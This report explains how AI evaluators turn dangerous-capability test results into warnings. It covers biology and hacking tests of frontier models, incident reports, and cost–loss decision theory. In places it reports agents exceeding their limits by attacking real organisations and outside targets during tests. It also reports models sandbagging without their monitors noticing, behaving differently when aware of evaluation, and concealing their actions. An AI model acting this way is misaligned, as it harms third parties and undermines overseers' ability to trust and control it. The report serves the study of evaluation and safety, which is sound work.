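# How AI evaluators should issue and communicate warnings about dangerous capabilities

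## What does an AI evaluator find, and what is a warning?

AI evaluators are people and organisations that test artificial intelligence models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as assisting a biological attack or breaking into computer systems. The models are mostly large language models, which can answer questions in text, write code, operate software and work on one task for many hours. A finding is what a test showed and how uncertain that result is. A warning is a message that passes the finding on so that its recipients can act to prevent harm.

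### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models, and they see the most. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a well-documented case. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, OpenAI's staff ran some tests on "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse dangerous requests. They could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. One test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which no outsider could have assembled. A developer also chooses what the public learns. OpenAI withheld the names of the products whose security Astra defeated in the laboratory, because the flaws might still be open. That is a good reason, but readers have to take the result on trust.

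Independent evaluators depend on the access the developer gives them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, but had fast access with a visible chain of thought on only two of them. It could not read the reasoning of the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for some comparisons. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, received a helpful-only version as well as the ordinary one, and the security company Irregular tested hacking. OpenAI's document summarises the results of all three. Outside evaluators may be getting closer access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

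The third kind of evaluator is a government institute. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a new test for Astra after other models had attacked real open-source software projects. It put the model in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly ruled it out. A state body can presumably take such a result to ministers more easily than a non-profit can. But the developer again published the system card's account of the test.

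### One test, step by step

A dangerous-capability test starts from a threat. For biology, OpenAI asks whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It hypothesizes that the main obstacle for a novice is a lack of laboratory skill, above all the unwritten knowledge of what to do when an experiment goes wrong.

Evaluators test this with a proxy task, a harmless task that should require the same skill, because having novices grow dangerous viruses would be irresponsible. OpenAI used 322 virology questions from SecureBio, which PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because there are 16 possible combinations with four statements and 1,024 with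 ten.

The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's best performance. OpenAI varied the prompts and the scaffolding, which is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. A model that refuses to answer scores badly even if it knows the answer, so OpenAI also reports a score that counts refusals as correct. Astra scored 55.78% on the virology questions, and 63.11% with this adjustment.

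Evaluators then need a baseline to compare the score with. SecureBio had given the questions to 36 virology experts, whose mean score was 22.1%. An expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as its indicative threshold. Astra scored about twice that. OpenAI ran three more tests of laboratory knowledge in the same way.

| Test | Score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold from experts |
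|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the line on three of the four tests and, as a precaution, treats it as having "High" capability in biology. On one of these three, the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, Astra would fall well short without the adjustment, which accounts for 16 questions. Two of the tests may also have become too easy to tell strong models apart, and OpenAI is considering dropping them. OpenAI also says that studies of real laboratory work could still change its conclusion. The finding is therefore that Astra solves written virology problems better than most experts do. The claim that a novice could make a virus with its help is an inference from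 that finding and is much less certain.

### How scores become levels

"High" is a capability threshold, a level of ability that a developer sets in advance and ties to extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A Critical model could open "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during its development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI still applied both levels to Astra in September 2026, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that a rewrite was under way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has changed its system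 more. Its first policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and called the safeguards for each an AI Safety Level, or ASL. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. According to Anthropic (2026), it introduced published safety goals and "Risk Reports" that quantify risk across all the company's deployed models, and three smaller revisions had followed by May. A text from 2025 that mentions "ASL-3" therefore describes an older system.

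People can interpret the wording of these thresholds in more than one way. In April 2026, Anthropic had to clarify its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could have meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or merely doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic meant the pace. Imprecise wording is common in other developers' policies too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria from established risk management. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover written policies, which may differ from what the companies do.

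### Why a finding is uncertain in both directions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators learn much more when a model completes a task than when it fails. Success shows that the model can do at least that much, but failure may only mean that it needed a better prompt, further training or different scaffolding. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows (a common kind of memory bug) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With better scaffolding from a project named Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

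They also worried that performance on a proxy may not carry over to real attacks, because real attackers do not pick their tasks from a standard set. Dangerous abilities could arrive at the same time as the weaker "precursor" abilities that evaluators hope to see first. A model might also sandbag, or underperform on purpose. They thought the problem was more tractable for misuse by humans, because evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out what the model can do. But in their view, the evaluations of 2024 did not meet even that standard.

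The asymmetry still holds in 2026. OpenAI calls its Astra results "a lower bound on potential capabilities". Elicitation has probably improved. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, whereas OpenAI and SecureBio both tested helpful-only versions of Astra. Yet OpenAI still inferred safety from failure. On four tests of biological design, Astra scored below OpenAI's thresholds for Critical capability, so OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical in biology. On one of these tests, about which coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, Astra's best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and they rest partly on a survey of 14 experts. The gap may well be real, but the GPT-4 Turbo case shows how much a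 score can change when the model stays the same.

Tests can also overstate what a model can do, which Barnett and Thiergart discuss less. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had met some of these flaws in its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. The attack worked, but it was evidence of memory as much as of skill. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which is much harder to attribute to memory.

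Even good evidence can leave room to argue about which capability level a model has reached. OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity includes a model that can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The company's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating-system kernel as targets, supervised it for safety and offered it no ideas of their own. Astra produced its first working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It successfully attacked the kernel within 12 hours. In Irregular's tests, however, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI judged that Astra had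 met the threshold. Its own demonstrations support that, but it is a matter of judgement how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened".

Barnett and Thiergart's concern about models that behave differently under test has become more urgent. At one high setting of reasoning effort, Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Given so much awareness and so little time, Apollo does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw substantial evidence about the model either way. Astra also often considered that UK AISI's hacking exercise might be a simulation. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they are unreal, the 60 runs are weaker evidence of danger than they seem. OpenAI reports that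 Astra can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI saw this when it pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding is not evidence that Astra does this habitually.

As a result, some developers cannot give a clear answer. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

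### A finding, a warning and a decision

On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI published a notice that shows how a finding, a warning and a decision differ. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the finding, which was that the company could not rule out Critical capability after strong preliminary test results. The notice itself was the warning, addressed to the public and to security specialists. OpenAI also announced its decision to pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, it had more evidence and a firmer finding that Astra met the Critical threshold. It nevertheless decided to release Astra because it judged its new safeguards sufficient, so the more permissive decision did not contradict the more alarming finding.

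A finding, a warning and a decision about release depend on different things. A finding should depend on the evidence alone. Whether to warn also depends on who could act and on how much harm a false alarm or a missed danger would do, so evaluators must separately settle how probable the danger has to be before they warn. The decision also depends on the model's benefits and the quality of the safeguards. An outside evaluator can produce findings and perhaps warn, but it cannot hold back a release. A developer does all three, and when it announces that a model has reached a level such as Critical, it also triggers expensive duties for itself. That gives it a motive to understate the danger, even if it never does so.

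With hindsight, anyone can sort warnings by whether the danger appeared.

| | The danger appears | The danger does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **Nobody warned** | Miss | Correct silence |

False reassurance, which has no cell of its own in the table, is a claim that there is little or no danger when the evidence does not support it. The claim should be judged on the evidence at the time, so it is still unfounded even if the danger never appears. In AI testing, an easy way to make this mistake is to report "our tests did not find this ability" as "the model does not have it".

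The columns are harder to apply to AI than to a volcano, because "the danger" can mean the capability or the harm. If it means the capability, OpenAI's August notice was a correct warning, and the company's own further tests confirmed it within four weeks. If it means the harm, the notice would count as a false alarm unless somebody used Astra to do serious damage, even if the safeguards that followed the warning prevented that damage. Misses are also difficult to count, because an ability that no one has managed to elicit looks the same as one that is absent. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% looked like a modest result until someone wrote better scaffolding.

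## How have dangerous findings been announced so far?

Since May 2025, developers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a United Nations panel of scientists have announced dangerous findings about AI models, each in its own format. OpenAI's notice of August 2026 was one of these announcements. Some are capability warnings, which concern what a model could do, and others are incident reports, which describe what a model has already done. People who write a capability warning have to judge whether a test result would carry over to the outside world, while those who write an incident report know that something happened there but often cannot tell how likely it is to happen again.

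### Two precautions about biology

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced tighter security for its new model Claude Opus 4, to make it harder to misuse for weapons development (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). It was the first model the company had placed under its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. ASL-2 required the company to defend against opportunistic attempts to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while ASL-3 required defences against sophisticated non-state attackers.

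Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was dangerous. *Activating ASL3 protections* explained that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the new protections. Anthropic's policy required the higher level if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began building the safeguards while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, because it expected that later models might. That must have made the precaution easier to take when the evidence on Opus 4 turned out to be unclear.

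OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and operate software for its users. It was the first system that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. The company said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In both announcements, the developers mainly told the public what they were doing themselves.

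TIME published a story about Opus 4 before Anthropic had announced the model, then temporarily took the story down. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the same day, summarised the story as saying that evaluators had found the model "may be able to" help novices build biological weapons. This is compatible with what Anthropic wrote, but it sounds like a discovery, whereas Anthropic was describing a question it had not settled. Although Anthropic had warned about its own product, the post accused it of retreating from its promises and pointed out that such safety policies were voluntary in the United States.

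### Claude Mythos and the argument about hype

Anthropic's next major warning required much more of other people. On 7 April 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts how Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders controlled access to the model and thus an advantage over attackers. This access gave at least some recipients of the warning a way to act on it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the initiative's cost at more than $100 million.

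Outsiders still had only Anthropic's word for the danger. The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes in *That Mythos moment* that governments thought they needed independent verification, and that AISI was well placed to provide it because it had been running the same kinds of hacking tests on models since 2023. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. AISI published its results six days after Anthropic's announcement.

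AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. AISI estimates that its 32-step range, "The Last Ones", would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that the failure was weak evidence about industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first.

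The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because its test ranges had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. It then gave organisations ordinary security advice: install updates, control who has access and keep logs.

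Readers interpreted AISI's findings differently. The Star reports that security experts cited them widely. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, focused on the limits and concluded that it was still unclear whether the "much-hyped" model was the fundamental threat that Anthropic described. AISI's text supported both readings, but later results weakened Quinn's. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. It remained unclear how the model would perform against well-defended networks.

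Other sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI describes one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. This is a fair objection to any claim that Mythos was unique, but a much weaker one to the claim that it was dangerous, because two models can be dangerous at once. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the simulated attacks, which suggests that the ability was real and spreading. The suspicion of self-interest is harder to dismiss, because a company that calls its product too powerful to release is also advertising it. Only tests by somebody else can show whether such a claim is more than advertising.

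The United States government, by contrast, evidently thought that Anthropic had done too little. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Hersman, who studies national security risks at the research organisation GovAI, the government forced the company on 12 June to take down Mythos and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards in some cases but not universally. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides had no shared facts and invented the rules as they played. She complains that nobody had decided beforehand what should follow from a warning about the model, though she does not dispute that it was hazardous.

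### A harder test, and a warning with instructions

AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, and it has no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run cost an estimated $50 in model usage. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

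AISI attached many caveats, which Zorz (2026) lists in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The models' safeguards were off. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack, and AISI had disabled one set of Windows defences for technical reasons. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, the models might have done better with more money, better scaffolding or a human helper. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, was less restrained on X, where he wrote that the models "blew through" the tests, a phrase that appeared in Constantin's headline.

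The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on computer security, published its own warning the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which applied a laboratory result to British organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the central judgement, that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models would break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet basic standards. The NCSC added that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. It expected models that anyone can download to reach similar ability during 2027. It told organisations to disconnect whatever does not need the internet and to patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". This warning probably gave its audience more usable information than any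 other announcement in this period.

Even so, it can take months to learn whether such a warning was right. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned that AI would transform hacking within months. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin also found the warning vague because it was unclear what the "fundamental transformation" would be. On 3 November, the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had still not seen attackers exploit more flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

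Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, so it would have been premature to dismiss the June warning as a false alarm in October. But the new attacks only partly fit the warning. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to exploit familiar weaknesses. This is a different danger from a frontier model breaking into a hardened network on its own.

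### The AI Security Institute reports on itself

In 2026, AISI announced an incident in its own testing. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine hacking test. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, which covered seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of those runs, an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own) had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and called the activity "potentially harmful". The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

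The result of 10 out of 122 does not establish a general rate of about 8%, because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as was common in such tests. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs without this fault. AISI described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new", but could not tell how far the agents believed that they were in a fictional scenario, or how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

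AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery, according to Cyber Daily. Before publishing, it had notified GitHub, the software-sharing platform where the agents had been active, and worked with it to inform the users the agents had contacted. It had also written to other affected parties, and it planned an independent review by the evaluator METR. AISI recommended basic security measures to businesses. It advised other evaluators to justify internet access each time they grant it, monitor tests as they run and assume that a capable model may go beyond its task.

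Much of the reaction focused on the fact that this had happened before, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents shortly earlier. The software developer Willison (2026) began his note on the report with "It happened again", and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* made the same point in its title. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* treated the report as a sign of lax safeguards around testing. Muncaster's (2026) *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, came close to the same criticism when he said that detecting problems after the fact would not be enough.

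AISI had largely conceded this. It wrote that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered "quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. This is implausible for AISI's incident, because AISI does not sell models and much of its report describes its own mistakes.

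The institute also paused its highest-risk hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work. With support from the NCSC, it had made the changes it promised in August, which it described as the first phase of a longer programme. The pause overlapped with OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September. AISI did test that model for unsanctioned attacks in simulation, but an evaluator that stops its riskiest tests is less able to warn about new capabilities. On 23 October, AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

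### The UN panel's brief

People who ran no tests can also announce dangerous findings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, appointed by the UN General Assembly but serving in a personal capacity. Its first thematic brief covers a summer 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel released an unedited version of the brief on 21 September, while world leaders were gathering in New York for the Assembly.

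Everyone agreed that the break-in had happened, but it was unclear what to conclude from it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two interpretations. The panel's default interpretation is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. The other, which it considers graver, blames the way developers now train agents. On this view, agents can acquire their own goals, deliberately disobey safety instructions and conceal their actions. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three had now come together in a real system.

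The panel found "no assurance" that humans can reliably control AI agents today. It was careful neither to predict a severe loss of control nor to treat its uncertainty as evidence that these systems would stay controllable. The press release is less careful elsewhere, for instance in the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

The panel's requests were also general. It pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, and called for adapting these and developing new ones. This is partly because the General Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. Still, the press release would have told a minister that the panel was worried, but very little about what to do first.

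### No common scale, wording or timing

Only the developers assigned levels to their findings, and each used its own scale. ASL-3 and High both covered help with biological weapons, but an outsider cannot tell from the names how they compare. AISI has tended to report performance on its hardest range at the time, and it builds harder ranges as models improve. Finishing the hardest range in April therefore demonstrated much less capability than finishing the hardest one in December. To convey how serious the December result was, AISI used OpenAI's scale and said that the result supported the company's rating of "Critical".

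The wording varied just as much. "Not yet determined", "cannot say for sure", "possible – perhaps likely" and "no assurance" all express doubt, but a reader cannot rank them by probability. Some describe a gap in the evidence and others estimate a danger.

The timing of announcements has depended on other events. Anthropic announced ASL-3 with a product launch, and the UN panel published during a diplomatic meeting. AISI took a week to report its own incident. It finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. AISI tested the model without safeguards, so the public version was presumably less dangerous, but organisations that needed the NCSC's advice could have benefited from getting it sooner.

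There is also no agreed way to withdraw or lower a warning. The best-documented revisions so far have been upward. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026, then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI's 1 October post ended a pause in testing and left the August warning unchanged. Anthropic has rewritten the policy behind ASL-3 since its Opus 4 announcement, so anyone reading that announcement today has to work out from later documents whether it still holds.

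## How strong must the evidence be before warning?

Weather forecasters established long ago that a warning is worth issuing if, on average, it prevents more harm than it causes. If the danger could do great harm and the warning would do little, a probability of a few per cent is enough, even though most such warnings will be false alarms.

### The cost–loss rule

The principle is known as the cost–loss rule, and forecasters trace it to a paper on weather warnings that Anders Ångström published in 1922. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives it for someone deciding whether to protect against an event such as ice on a road. Protection costs C whether or not ice forms, and ice without protection causes a loss of L. If the probability of ice is p, the average loss from doing nothing is pL. Protection is therefore worthwhile when pL is greater than C, which is the same as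 p being greater than C/L.

Few warnings prevent all of the harm. If a warning prevents a share r of it, the four possible outcomes cost:

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Warn** | C + (1 − r)L | C |
| **Do not warn** | L | 0 |

The average cost of warning is C + p(1 − r)L, and the average cost of silence is pL. Warning is cheaper when prL is greater than C, which gives the rule:

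**warn when p > C/(rL)**

Suppose a warning costs 1 unit of money and the harm would cost 20. If the warning would prevent all the harm, it is justified when the probability of harm is above 1/20, or 5%. If it would prevent only half, the threshold doubles to 10%, because the same spending prevents half as much harm. A warning that nobody can act on prevents no harm, so it isn't justified at any probability.

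Low thresholds are normal in practice. Richardson lists estimates of C/L from several trades: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for choosing how much fuel an aircraft carries, and 0.125 for gritting roads. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out the ratio for Aesop's shepherd boy. Each shout costs the village $60, because six villagers lose an hour's work worth $10 each, and a wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs it $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, even though up to 90% of his shouts could then be false alarms.

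For an AI evaluator, C includes the staff time of everyone who has to respond, and perhaps a delayed release. The probability p is the chance that the model has the dangerous capability. L is the harm that such a model would do if nobody were warned, averaged over all cases, including those in which nobody misuses it.

### The biology example

To convert a test result into a probability that a model is dangerous, an evaluator needs three numbers: the probability of danger before the test (the prior), the share of dangerous models that test positive (the sensitivity), and the share of harmless models that test positive (the false-positive rate).

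Suppose an evaluator tests a new model for the ability to help a novice make a dangerous virus. Before the test, the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. The test flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured them for a real biology test. Out of 1,000 such models, 20 would be dangerous and 980 harmless. The test would flag 16 of the dangerous ones and 49 of the harmless ones. Of those 65 flagged models, 16 would be dangerous, so a flagged model has about a 25% chance of being dangerous.

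That is well above the 10% threshold for a warning that prevents half the harm, so the evaluator should warn, even though three in four of these warnings would be false alarms. Over the 1,000 models, the 65 warnings would do 65 units of harm. The 16 dangerous models that the test caught would still do half their harm, or 160 units, and the four it missed would do 80. The total is 305 units, compared with 400 if the evaluator never warned.

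The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the false-alarm ratio. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless models that the test wrongly flags, which is 5% here, while the false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are wrong, which is 75%. The ratio is so much higher because the base rate of dangerous models is low. Harmless models outnumber them by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among harmless models produces more positives than all the dangerous models together. The test is still useful, because a positive result raises the probability of danger from 2% to 25%, though a critic who saw only the 49 false alarms might conclude otherwise.

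### Why a second test adds less than it seems to

The same calculation is shorter using odds. A prior of 2% is odds of 1 to 49. A positive result multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 16 here because a dangerous model is 16 times as likely as a harmless one to test positive (80% divided by 5%). A second positive from an equally good and fully independent test would multiply the odds by 16 again, bringing the probability that the model is dangerous to about 84%.

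If two tests are fully independent, a harmless model that falsely tests positive on the first is no more likely than other harmless models to do so on the second. Two tests of the same model rarely meet this condition. If both consist of written questions, a model trained on a great deal of text but unable to guide anyone through real laboratory work may pass both for the same reason. Suppose that, among models that test positive the first time, 50% of the harmless ones and 90% of the dangerous ones test positive again. The second positive then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by only 1.8, which raises the probability from 25% to 37%, far short of 84%. The four laboratory-knowledge tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra all relied on written problems, so they should count as much less than four separate pieces of evidence.

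The same problem arises within a single test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that test writers produce many prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the answers, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. An expert who tries a hundred attacks, adapting each to the last, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because an independent repeat would have to start from scratch with a different operator or random seed. Independent repeats reduce only the error due to chance. If the test measures the wrong skill, the evaluator needs a different method, such as watching novices do harmless laboratory work with the model's help.

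### A private notice and a public alarm

Warnings differ in cost, so one finding can justify a quiet message and not a loud one. Let the warning in the biology example, with its cost of 1 unit, be a private notice to the developer and a government institute. A public alarm would probably prevent more harm, say 90%, because more people could act on it. It would also cost more, say 5 units, since it might frighten people, damage a company that had done nothing wrong and tell attackers which model to try. The expected total costs are then:

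| | One positive result (25%) | Two independent positives (84%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tell nobody** | 4.9 | 16.8 |
| **Private notice** | 3.5 | 9.4 |
| **Public alarm** | 5.5 | 6.7 |

After one positive result, the notice has the lowest expected loss, and a public alarm would be worse than silence. After two independent positives, the alarm has the lowest expected loss. The alarm becomes better than the notice once the probability that the danger is real passes 50%. It adds 4 units of loss compared with the notice but, if the danger is real, prevents another 40% of the harm, or 8 units, which gives a threshold of 4/8. An evaluator who compared the alarm only with silence would get a threshold of 28% and go public too early.

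Economou, Stephenson and colleagues apply this method to rain warnings in four colours in *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*. They assign a loss to every combination of warning and weather, then choose the colour with the lowest expected loss. In their table for a householder, heavy rain with no warning has a loss of 100 points, a needless red warning 40 and a needless yellow warning 5, so a yellow warning needs much weaker evidence than a red one.

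### Moving the threshold or improving the test

Evaluators can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before they count a result as positive. In the biology example, suppose a stricter pass mark cuts the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% but also cuts the sensitivity from 80% to 50%. False alarms fall from 49 to about 10 per 1,000 models, and the share of warnings that are false drops from 75% to 50%. But misses rise from 4 to 10, and the total cost rises from 305 units to 320. The stricter mark therefore does less good overall, even though a larger share of its warnings are correct.

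Signal detection theory treats a test's ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones separately from the threshold for issuing a warning. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a better test.

US tornado warnings show the difference between improving forecasts and changing the warning threshold. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) reports that forecasters warned of 26% of tornadoes in advance in 1986 and 70% in 2011, while the false-alarm ratio slowly fell. A lower threshold alone would have produced more false alarms, so forecasting must have improved. In 2012, the default warning duration became shorter, and forecasters apparently began to put more weight on avoiding false alarms. The false-alarm ratio fell again, but the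 share of tornadoes with advance warning also fell, to about half from 2013 to 2016. The average lead time for those tornadoes dropped from 18.8 minutes before the change to 15.6 after it.

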